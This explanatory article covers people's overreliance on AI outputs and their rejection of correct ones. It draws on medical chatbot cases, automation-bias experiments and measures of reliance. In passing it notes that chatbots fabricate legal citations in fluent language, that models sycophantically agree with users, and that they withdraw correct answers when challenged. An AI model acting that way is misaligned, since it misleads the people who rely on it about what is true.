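# Overreliance on AI and unwarranted rejection of its answers when people cannot judge them

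## What are overreliance and unwarranted rejection?

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Unwarranted rejection, which research papers usually call underreliance, means refusing or ignoring an output that is correct. The output may be a chatbot's reply about a symptom, a warning on a control panel or a clause in a draft contract. Both errors are harder to avoid when people have to act but cannot easily check whether the output is right.

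A case from a Swiss hospital shows both errors. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had episodes of double vision within days of a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. His specialist thought the episodes harmless and advised him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they did, the man already suspected a stroke, but he hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip, so he asked ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model) whether visual disturbance was possible after such a procedure. ChatGPT answered that it was, listed medication, blood pressure changes and nerve stimulation as possible causes, and added that in most cases the disturbance soon passes. He stayed at home until a third episode about a day later, when he called an ambulance.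 The hospital's doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

The reassurance was wrong for this man and he accepted it, which is overreliance. The same answer also included correct advice to tell his physician about any visual disturbance after the procedure, but the case report mentions no contact with a doctor between the chat and the ambulance. Saenger and colleagues treat the case as blind reliance, but he would have been better off relying on the whole answer.

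### The four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and a person accepts it or rejects it. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), set the combinations out in a two-by-two table. With this report's terms and some examples it looks like this:

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
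|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct acceptance: a man having a heart attack reads that he should call an ambulance, and calls one | Unwarranted rejection: a woman with cancer dismisses a chatbot's suggestion that she has it |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance: a man with cancer reads that cancer is unlikely and puts off seeing a doctor | Correct rejection: a lawyer looks up a citation, finds no such case and deletes it |

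The three patients are real. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi, 2026) describes a man in his early sixties who took his symptoms for toothache or fatigue. He typed them into a chatbot, got an instruction to contact emergency services, repeated the query twice with the same result, and had his family call an ambulance eleven minutes after the symptoms began. Doctors placed a stent in a coronary artery that was 99% blocked, restoring normal blood flow. Marly Garnreiter, a 27-year-old Parisian, asked ChatGPT about her night sweats and itching after medical tests had found nothing, and got the answer that she might have blood cancer. By her account in NDTV's *ChatGPT Diagnoses Woman With Cancer, Year Later, Doctors Confirm It* (2025), her friends were sceptical and she moved on; nearly a year later, doctors diagnosed Hodgkin lymphoma. The man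 who put off seeing a doctor is Warren Tierney, from Ireland, whose oesophageal cancer was at a late stage when doctors found it. The OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, describes his case.

The heart-attack patient and Tierney both described symptoms to a chatbot and acted on answers they had no training to judge. One is in the top row of the table and the other in the bottom row because only one of the answers was correct, and neither man could tell whether his was. A single good outcome is therefore no evidence that a person can tell good answers from bad ones, and neither is a run of good outcomes if the system is usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes this point about accurate systems, whose users can score well by complying with everything. It reserves the term "appropriate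 reliance" for people who accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice because they can distinguish the two. That ability is called discrimination, and it is different from a general readiness to accept or reject advice.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer makes 20 errors of overreliance and no unwarranted rejections. Then a warning label makes the user more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they accept 50 answers more or less at random. On average, they now accept 10 wrong answers and reject 40 correct ones, which means they reject four correct answers for every wrong one they avoid. How much this hurts depends on what the user does instead of accepting the AI's answers. Users can reduce both errors at once only by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For this reason, *Measuring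 the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on designing work tests in which candidates may use AI, calls for measuring both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

The same people can make both errors on the same task. In the question-answering games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams played with two AI models. They rejected correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and overrelied on the AI, replacing their own correct answer with its wrong one, in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. When both models gave the same wrong answer, the share of teams abandoning a correct one rose above 10%. When one model agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams failed to take correct advice from the other 64.5% of the time. Looking for agreement is sensible when people cannot judge an answer themselves, but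 in these games it led them into both errors.

The table simplifies in three ways. Passi and colleagues call correct rejection "correct self-reliance" and require that the person already had the right answer, since someone can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one. They also note that most studies treat an output as wholly right or wholly wrong, whereas generative systems often produce something partly correct, as in the Swiss case. Finally, the table sorts people by outcome, which leaves open whether it can be reasonable to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Garnreiter's tests, for example, were normal when she dismissed the suggestion.

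### Following a wrong prompt and missing what the machine missed

Overreliance comes in two forms. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied both as automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own.

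*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave instructions that contradicted the instruments on another six.

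On the six silent events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On the six false instructions, students followed 3.92 on average. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. These were undergraduates earning course credit, so the figures are weak evidence of how often trained pilots would make these errors. They show that people will follow a wrong instruction even when the same screen shows evidence against it that they know is reliable. A tool can also improve average performance while creating errors that its users would not have made alone. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it.

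An error of omission fits the two-by-two table only if silence counts as an output meaning "nothing wrong here". That is a fair reading of a warning system's silence. Omissions are easier to overlook with a chatbot, because there is always some text to read and nothing in it shows that an item is missing. The Swiss patient followed a reassurance, but an omission misled him at least as much. Stroke was not among the causes in the published excerpt of his chat, and he gave up a suspicion he had started with. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether such symptoms could be a stroke, the answer was that they could, with a warning against delaying care. Most discussion of language models concerns errors of commission, which are easier to count. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often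 describe overreliance as an error of commission.

### Reliance is not trust

Reliance is an act that an observer can record, such as staying at home or pressing the button, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the review that did most to establish this distinction, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They argue that beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

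Trust and reliance are only loosely linked, because other factors also affect whether people use a system. An operator may trust a system but still do the job by hand because switching the system on would take longer. Ibrahim and colleagues list reasons for relying on a system that have little to do with trusting it, including saving time, reducing workload and finding out what it can do. For example, a junior employee with a deadline in an hour may think poorly of a chatbot's summary and send it anyway.

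The students in Skitka's study thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They followed its false instructions anyway, so an inflated opinion of the aid cannot explain why. For the same reason, a survey of how far people trust chatbots does not measure overreliance. Measuring it requires observing what people do with correct and incorrect outputs.

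Trust still matters because it guides reliance when people cannot fully understand the system. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what a system can do, and distrust when trust falls short of it. They add that someone may trust a system as a whole, or trust some of its functions and doubt others. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies this to lawyers, who can check a tool's work in proportion to the risk only if they know which tasks the tool does well and which it does poorly.

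### Why a person may be unable to judge an output

The patients above lacked subject knowledge. A layman could not have told from the text of an answer about double vision that a likely cause was missing, but someone with medical knowledge could have, so the obvious remedy is to ask such a person. The Swiss patient, for example, knew where the emergency department was and could have asked there.

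Other people have the knowledge to judge an answer but lack the time or means to use it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations of nonexistent cases. A lawyer can tell whether a case is real by looking it up. The obstacle is verification cost, the time, effort and knowledge needed to find out whether an output is right. Passi and colleagues argue that generative AI increases it by quickly producing large amounts of new material, and that users who skip the check tend to take the output's fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. The line between being unable to check and not bothering to is blurred here, and it depends a good deal on workload and on what an employer pays people to do.

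Some work also exceeds what any available person knows, so nobody can assess it directly, however much time they have. A second opinion does not help, and anyone who supervises such work needs indirect evidence. Reliance is hard to study in this situation because an experimenter without an answer key cannot say which answers people were wrong to accept. Passi and colleagues observe that most if not all studies assume somebody already knows which outputs are correct. Most experiments therefore study people who cannot judge an answer that the experimenter can, and it is an open question how far their results carry over to work that nobody can judge.

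Ibrahim and colleagues worry about people who defer to language models on questions without an agreed right answer, such as life choices or ethical judgments. This deference may well be harmful, but "accepting a wrong output" does not describe it well when nobody can say what the correct output would have been.

### From cockpits to chatbots

Research on the two errors began with automated systems that steered and monitored other machines. Lee and See describe an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not intervene as it flew them into a crash, and the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to notice a broken navigation system until the ship ran aground. By contrast, they describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the field's main terms. Use is switching automation on or off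 at will, misuse is overreliance on it, and disuse is neglecting it, which they found is commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who work with the system. They added that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may result from a designer's or manager's decision.

Lee and See's review followed in 2004. Researchers who had focused on control systems then also began studying algorithms that give advice, such as a forecast or a recommendation. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use these algorithms. Advice suits experiments well because a participant can answer, see the advice and answer again, which lets the researcher record how often people accept correct advice and how often they catch incorrect advice.

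Language models gave researchers a different kind of system to study. Skitka's aid handled three types of event, had a measurable accuracy rate, and sat beside accurate gauges. A chatbot answers almost any question in fluent prose, with no gauges beside it and no known error rate for the question at hand. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this breadth can create an illusion of universal competence, since good answers on one subject are little evidence of good answers on the next. The user's wording is also part of the system's input, as the Swiss case showed. Asking "are you sure?", a natural way to test a human adviser, works badly too. Passi and colleagues report that the models of the time often apologised and withdrew correct answers when challenged.

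Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. Incidents involving overreliance grew in number as AI spread, and their share of all incidents did not fall over the decade. In July 2026 a former pastor in Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. OpenAI says its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. However, lawsuits and incident databases are a poor guide to the balance between overreliance and unwarranted rejection, because a person who ignores good advice, unlike one who follows bad advice, usually has no chat log or anyone to blame, and may never learn that the advice was good.

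## When is it reasonable to follow an answer one cannot check?

Suppose an automated system is right 99% of the time, its user is right 50% of the time, and nothing about an answer shows whether it is wrong. The user should accept every answer. About once in a hundred cases they will accept a wrong one, which counts as overreliance, but any other policy would lead to more mistakes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) take these figures from earlier research on automation in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They conclude that if errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should always follow the AI when it performs better than they do on average, and never when it performs worse.

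### Outcomes and grounds

Researchers usually judge reliance by whether the accepted answer was wrong. One can also judge it by whether accepting the answer was the best policy given what the person knew at the time.

Judging reliance by its outcomes has practical advantages. An experimenter with an answer key can record outcomes without knowing what participants believed. Outcomes also reflect harm, since a patient who stays at home with a stroke is no safer for having reasoned well. However, people can only choose a policy for when to follow an answer, and counting outcomes can suggest the wrong policy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction in published studies. People working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should rely on it more. Yet when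 researchers sort the mistakes by outcome, they find most come from accepting wrong answers and call the problem overreliance.

People who accept wrong AI answers more often than they reject correct ones can still do better by relying on the AI more. In a hypothetical case, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 85 right. Its user, who would get 60 right alone, accepts 90 of the answers and replaces the other ten, chosen at random, with their own. On average, the user accepts 13.5 wrong answers and rejects 8.5 correct ones, so overreliance is the more common error. The 76.5 correct AI answers they accept and six correct answers of their own give a final score of 82.5, but accepting every AI answer would have scored 85.

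We should therefore count outcomes to measure how much harm reliance does, but examine people's reasons to judge whether they acted sensibly. The Swiss patient with double vision received a reassurance that was wrong, and he had poor reason to rely on it, since he already suspected a stroke and going to the emergency department was little trouble by comparison. Marly Garnreiter's case is harder to judge because her normal test results gave her some reason to doubt the chatbot's suggestion of blood cancer.

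### Deferring to someone who knows more

A person can have good grounds for accepting an answer without having any evidence about its subject. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a layman who has not done the research behind an expert's claim, could not do it, cannot assess the results and may not understand them. Hardwig holds that this person can still rationally believe the claim if he has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it. The layman's reasons concern the expert's training and systematic work, and they add nothing to the evidence for the claim.

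The argument for accepting this odd kind of reason is that anyone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude, untested and poorly informed beliefs, so rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". On this account, even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and diagnose himself.

This argument may not extend to AI, because Hardwig requires the chain of deference to end with somebody who has the evidence. A lawyer who trusts a colleague's citation assumes that the colleague, or someone the colleague trusts, has looked the case up. When a chatbot invents a case, nobody in the chain has read it, and the citation looks the same as a real one. Relying on AI may be more like relying on a thermometer. People trust a thermometer because somebody has tested thermometers, and they don't need to suppose that it has reasons for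 its readings. If so, the user needs evidence that the AI is accurate on the kind of question at hand.

The argument also assumes that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layman's. That is a safe assumption about doctors and medicine, but for an AI system it has to be established for each subject. Where the assumption doesn't hold, the argument doesn't justify deferring to the system.

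### Which cues carry over to AI

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence that could give the novice a reason to defer to one of them: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Chatbot users have a similar problem when an answer contradicts a doctor, another chatbot or their own hunch.

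Novices have trouble judging even human experts by their arguments, because they cannot assess the technical premises. They can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may also indicate mastery, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. With language models, smoothness is almost no evidence of expertise. Ibrahim and colleagues note that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and imitate experts' habits, such as citing sources. It is more useful to check the parts of an answer that a layman can verify, such as whether a cited case exists or whether the figures add up. An error there is a good reason to distrust the rest, but passing these checks is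 weaker evidence that the rest is right, since a system can do the arithmetic correctly and still give wrong medical advice.

A second opinion supports the first only if its source is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers add no support to the guru's view, because they would agree with him whether or not he was right.

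Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time. If a second, equally accurate model makes its errors independently and gives the same answer, the probability that the answer is right rises to 97% (0.85² divided by 0.85² + 0.15²). If the second model is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 85%. If the second model agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, it is still right about 85% of the time overall, but its agreement raises the probability only to about 88%.

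The heart-attack patient who asked a chatbot the same question three times got little independent confirmation. Repeating a question may expose an answer that varies by chance, but not an error the chatbot makes every time. Different products can also share errors, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that organisations which buy the same AI systems may all fail in the same way. A doctor who has examined the patient gives a better second opinion than another chatbot, because the doctor has evidence that neither chatbot had.

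Credentials are a less reliable guide to an AI model's competence than to a person's. A medical degree shows that other experts have found someone competent across a standard body of knowledge and methods. A model's high score on a medical exam does not justify the same confidence in its answers on neighbouring tasks, because a model's competence can be uneven in ways that a doctor's usually is not. An appraisal of the particular system on the particular task is a better guide to whether its answer can be trusted.

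Goldman illustrates bias among experts with a study of cancer-drug research, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. AI developers have commercial interests too, but the more immediate problem for a user is sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with the person they are talking to. A human adviser who confirms a client's view may have reached it independently, but when a sycophantic model confirms a view the user has just expressed, its agreement is little evidence that the view is correct. Users can reduce the problem by asking without revealing which answer they hope for.

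According to Goldman, track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices who cannot judge answers in a field can still assess a track record, he argues, because some answers become easier to check with time. Only an expert can say in advance whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether the prediction was right. Track records are also the cue that carries over best to AI, where they are much easier to build because a tester can ask the same system thousands of questions with known answers.

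A system's test record is a reason to trust an answer only if the system has not changed much since the tests and the tests resemble the user's question. A user's own experience is a poor substitute for systematic testing. A system that is right 85% of the time has about a one in five chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly, and users who cannot judge the answers may never learn which ones were wrong.

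### When to override and when to check

If following a wrong answer would be as harmful as rejecting a right one, it is reasonable for people to follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are, given all the available cues. The cues matter because an AI that is more accurate than a person on average may be less accurate than that person on answers that look suspicious.

Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, and the user's own answers are right 60% of the time, whether or not they suspect the AI is wrong. The user suspects 60% of the AI's errors and some of its correct answers, and replaces every answer they suspect with their own. The resulting accuracy depends on how often they suspect correct answers.

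| Per 100 questions | Suspicion on 10% of correct answers | Suspicion on 30% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers that seem suspicious | 15 × 0.60 = 9 | 15 × 0.60 = 9 |
| Correct AI answers that seem suspicious | 85 × 0.10 = 8.5 | 85 × 0.30 = 25.5 |
| Answers the user replaces | 9 + 8.5 = 17.5 | 9 + 25.5 = 34.5 |
| Correct replacements | 17.5 × 0.60 = 10.5 | 34.5 × 0.60 = 20.7 |
| Correct AI answers the user keeps | 85 − 8.5 = 76.5 | 85 − 25.5 = 59.5 |
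| Total correct | 10.5 + 76.5 = **87** | 20.7 + 59.5 = **80.2** |

Acting on suspicion raises accuracy from 85% to 87% in the first case and lowers it to 80.2% in the second, because the AI's accuracy on the suspicious answers differs. In the first case it is right on 8.5 of 17.5, or 49%, which is worse than the user's 60%. In the second it is right on 25.5 of 34.5, or 74%, so the user does better to accept these answers. Acting on suspicion helps only when the false-alarm rate is below about 16%, which means suspicion has to be nearly four times as common on wrong answers as on correct ones.

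Each user accepts only six wrong answers out of 100, compared with 15 for a user who accepts everything. A study that measured only overreliance would show the same improvement for both, even though one of them would have done better to ignore the suspicion.

The threshold also rises as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the suspicion works as it did in the first case, acting on it lowers accuracy from 95% to 93%. The user is as good at spotting errors as before, but there are fewer to find. People are bad at this kind of reasoning. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the familiar example of breast-cancer screening. If 1% of women have cancer and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. Patients and doctors often guess a much higher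 figure. Users of a very accurate AI may overrate their suspicions in the same way.

Whether it is reasonable to follow an answer also depends on whether following a wrong answer would do more harm than rejecting a right one. If a chatbot tells someone to call an ambulance, it may be reasonable to follow the advice even if it is probably wrong, because an unnecessary ambulance does much less harm than an untreated heart attack.

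A third option is often to check the answer. Checking is worthwhile when the expected loss it avoids is greater than the effort it takes. That loss is the probability of an error, multiplied by the chance that the check would find and fix it, multiplied by the harm of leaving it in place. Suppose an error causes the user in the first case an hour of extra work, and a ten-minute check finds and fixes every error. Of the 82.5 answers that do not seem suspicious, six are wrong, so checking one avoids an average of 4.4 minutes of extra work, which is less than the check takes. On a suspicious answer, the user's own replacement would be wrong 40% of the time, so checking avoids an average of 24 minutes, which is well over the ten minutes spent. If an error caused five hours of extra work, checking every answer would be worthwhile.

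Few people know any of these numbers about themselves or their tools. The rule still explains why two people can reasonably treat the same answer differently. A lawyer filing a brief and a student settling a bet are equally likely to be misled by an answer about a case, but the lawyer has far more to lose.

### What the measures record

Researchers have several ways of turning reliance into a number. Most of them compare a participant's answers before and after seeing the AI's advice.

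| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers |
| Switch fraction | Answers switched to the AI's ÷ cases of initial disagreement |
| Weight of advice | \|final estimate − initial estimate\| ÷ \|advice − initial estimate\| |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Cases where the person switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right |
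| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Cases where the person keeps their correct answer ÷ cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong |
| Retention rate | Cases where the AI is right and the person ends up right ÷ cases where the AI is right |
| Correction rate | Cases where the AI is wrong and the person ends up right ÷ cases where the AI is wrong |

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves a numerical estimate toward the advice they receive. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The figure would be the same whether the true value was 90 or 210, so it doesn't show whether the advice improved the estimate. It is undefined when the initial estimate and the advice are the same.

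The other measures can be compared using the earlier example if each question has two possible answers and the user's errors are independent of the AI's. In 100 questions, the user and the AI are both right on 51 and both wrong on six. They disagree on the other 43, where the AI is right 34 times and the user nine times.

| Policy | Accuracy | Agreement | Switch | RAIR | RSR | Retention | Correction |
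|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Override on suspicion, 10% false alarms | 87% | 91% | 80% | 90% | 60% | 96% | 36% |
| Override on suspicion, 30% false alarms | 80.2% | 84% | 64% | 70% | 60% | 88% | 36% |
| Override equally often as with 10% false alarms, but at random | 79.9% | 91% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 92% | 12% |
| Ignore the AI | 60% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

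The agreement rate and the switch fraction cannot distinguish a user who chooses well when to override the AI from one who overrides it at random, although the first is seven points more accurate. The agreement rate is also flawed because it is 57% even for a user who ignores the AI, since the two often reach the same answer independently.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) to deal with this coincidental agreement. These measures count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right, so that a change of mind is a response to the advice. The pair is an improvement, but neither number means much alone. RSR is 60% for both suspicious users, although overriding the AI helps one and hurts the other. Averaging the two would be worse still, because the user with 30% false alarms would score 65% and the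 user who accepts everything 50%, even though the second user is more accurate.

A better test of whether people can tell correct advice from wrong advice is to compare how often they switch to each. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their minds. When the AI gave no explanation, participants who were initially wrong switched to correct advice 29.59% of the time (RAIR), and those who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice 71.87% of the time (RSR). Participants therefore switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as to correct advice. They seem to have been reluctant to switch in general and hardly better than chance at knowing when to, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

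The same experiment shows that a reasonable decision to ignore an AI can still count as underreliance. The researchers described the low RAIR as a severe share of underreliance. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but they had chosen reviews on which it was right only half the time, and participants in this group scored 55.5% before seeing its advice. The participants didn't know those figures, but someone who did would have been right to ignore the AI unless they could spot its errors.

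RAIR and RSR also leave out every case where the person and the AI start with the same answer because, as von Felten and colleagues explain, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. In the worked example, this removes 57 of the 100 questions, including all six on which both were wrong. The omission is serious for chatbots, which may confirm a user's mistake and make the user surer of it. Some researchers classify all eight combinations of initial answer, advice and final answer, but only two of the 22 studies in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* did so.

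Both measures also need an initial answer, which someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug may not have. Asking for a guess provides one, but may make the person think harder than they otherwise would. The retention and correction rates avoid this problem because they need only the final answer. But they can't show whether a correct final answer came from judging the AI's advice or from knowing the subject. For example, the user who ignores the AI has the highest correction rate in the table.

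Two experiments on explanations show why reliance on correct and incorrect AI advice should be reported separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only highlighted features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. This pattern would fit participants becoming more willing to accept advice, whether good or bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a single score for "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When it was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper cautions against taking the higher score as evidence that participants got better at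 telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

### Separating misplaced reliance from poor discrimination

A person can lose accuracy by accepting too many or too few of an AI's answers, or by accepting the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues separate these losses by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. By their definition, overreliance is a reliance level above that of the ideal decision-maker, so the term describes a pattern of choices rather than a single acceptance.

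Their method uses four scores. The baseline is the better of the AI alone and the person alone. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and all the information about each case, and picks whichever answer is likelier to be right. Next comes the best score that this ideal decision-maker could get if forced to choose the AI's answer as often as the real person did. The last is the person's actual score. The losses are then:

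- Reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)
- Discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In the worked example with 10% false alarms, the baseline is 85 and the benchmark is 87, if the feeling of suspicion is the only information about each case. The user who overrides at random has the ideal reliance level, so the reliance loss is zero. The best score at that level is 87 and the actual score is 79.9, which gives a discrimination loss of about 3.6, or more than three times the possible gain from combining the user and the AI. This user's problem is which answers they override, so telling them to trust the AI more or less would not address it.

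The user with 30% false alarms has the opposite problem. Their benchmark is 85, the same as the baseline, because their suspicion is too unreliable to act on. The formulas cannot be used here because they would divide by zero, but in points this user loses 4.8, all from overriding too often. Their discrimination loss is zero because, given how often they override, they could not have chosen better cases. The user who accepts everything also has a discrimination loss of zero, but only because they never choose between cases, so a low discrimination loss does not prove that someone can discriminate.

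Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, and the results looked different once they separated the harm of accepting an AI's answers too often from the harm of accepting the wrong ones. In one experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the wrong answers. Making these participants more sceptical would have achieved little, whereas showing them where the AI tended to fail might have helped.

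In another study, Lai and Tan had people identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at it than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from considering the human's answer, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together than the AI does alone. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted text, but about the same reliance loss.

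People who cannot judge an answer may be unable to reach the benchmark. The main analysis treated the collected data as a complete picture of the task. Because each trial used a different text, the ideal decision-maker in effect knew which answer was right. Guo and colleagues describe this as an upper bound and report that a coarser estimate supported the same conclusions. Even so, the ideal decision-maker uses everything the information about a case could reveal, including what only an expert would notice. A layperson with a large discrimination loss may have done as well as a layperson could. The benchmark shows how much better someone could do with perfect use of the information, which is a higher standard than acting reasonably on what one knows.

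### How realistic the tasks are

Even with a good measure, an experiment is a poor guide to ordinary life if people behave differently in it. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used lay participants or crowd workers, seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Thirteen reported a measure of overreliance, but only eight reported a measure of underreliance. Most of the tasks also had fixed correct answers, unlike much of what people ask of chatbots.

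*Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that research has largely neglected realistic decisions. The two reviews share two authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

Low stakes are a particular problem in experiments because they change what it is reasonable to do. Participants in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues earned 12 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed payment. Spending five minutes on a review makes little sense for 12 cents, so someone who accepts a wrong verdict after a quick look may be acting reasonably. The same person might spend an hour checking an answer about their child's medicine. But outside the laboratory, that check may require an appointment or a professional's fee, and nobody asks for the person's own answer first, as the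 experiment did. The error rate in such an experiment could therefore be higher or lower than in everyday use, and the experiment alone cannot show which.

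## Why do people accept wrong answers?

People accept wrong AI answers partly to save the effort of checking them. They also tend to take fluent text as a sign of truth, to become less careful after a run of correct answers, and to feel more confident because the AI sounds confident. These causes often act together, and most experiments cannot fully separate them.

### Saving effort

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without carefully evaluating it. The users said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the result. Some knew they were skipping the check, while others realized it only afterwards, including one who discovered that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

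If effort were the only obstacle, people should at least catch errors that take little effort to find.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven short reasoning problems, each with an intuitive wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants had a chatbot (GPT-4o) built into the survey, which they were free to ignore. Hidden prompts made it randomly give the correct answer to some problems and the intuitive wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

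In the first study, 359 people took part in a university laboratory. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers (25 points more) and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones (14 points fewer, though the paper's abstract gives 15). Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

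Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates how much the chatbot misled them, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Participants opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the problems where it was wrong. If its presence made no difference on the others, the whole loss in accuracy came from that 52.8%, where accuracy must have fallen by about 27 points. By this rough estimate, participants followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they saw, but only about 27 of those replaced an answer they would otherwise have got right.

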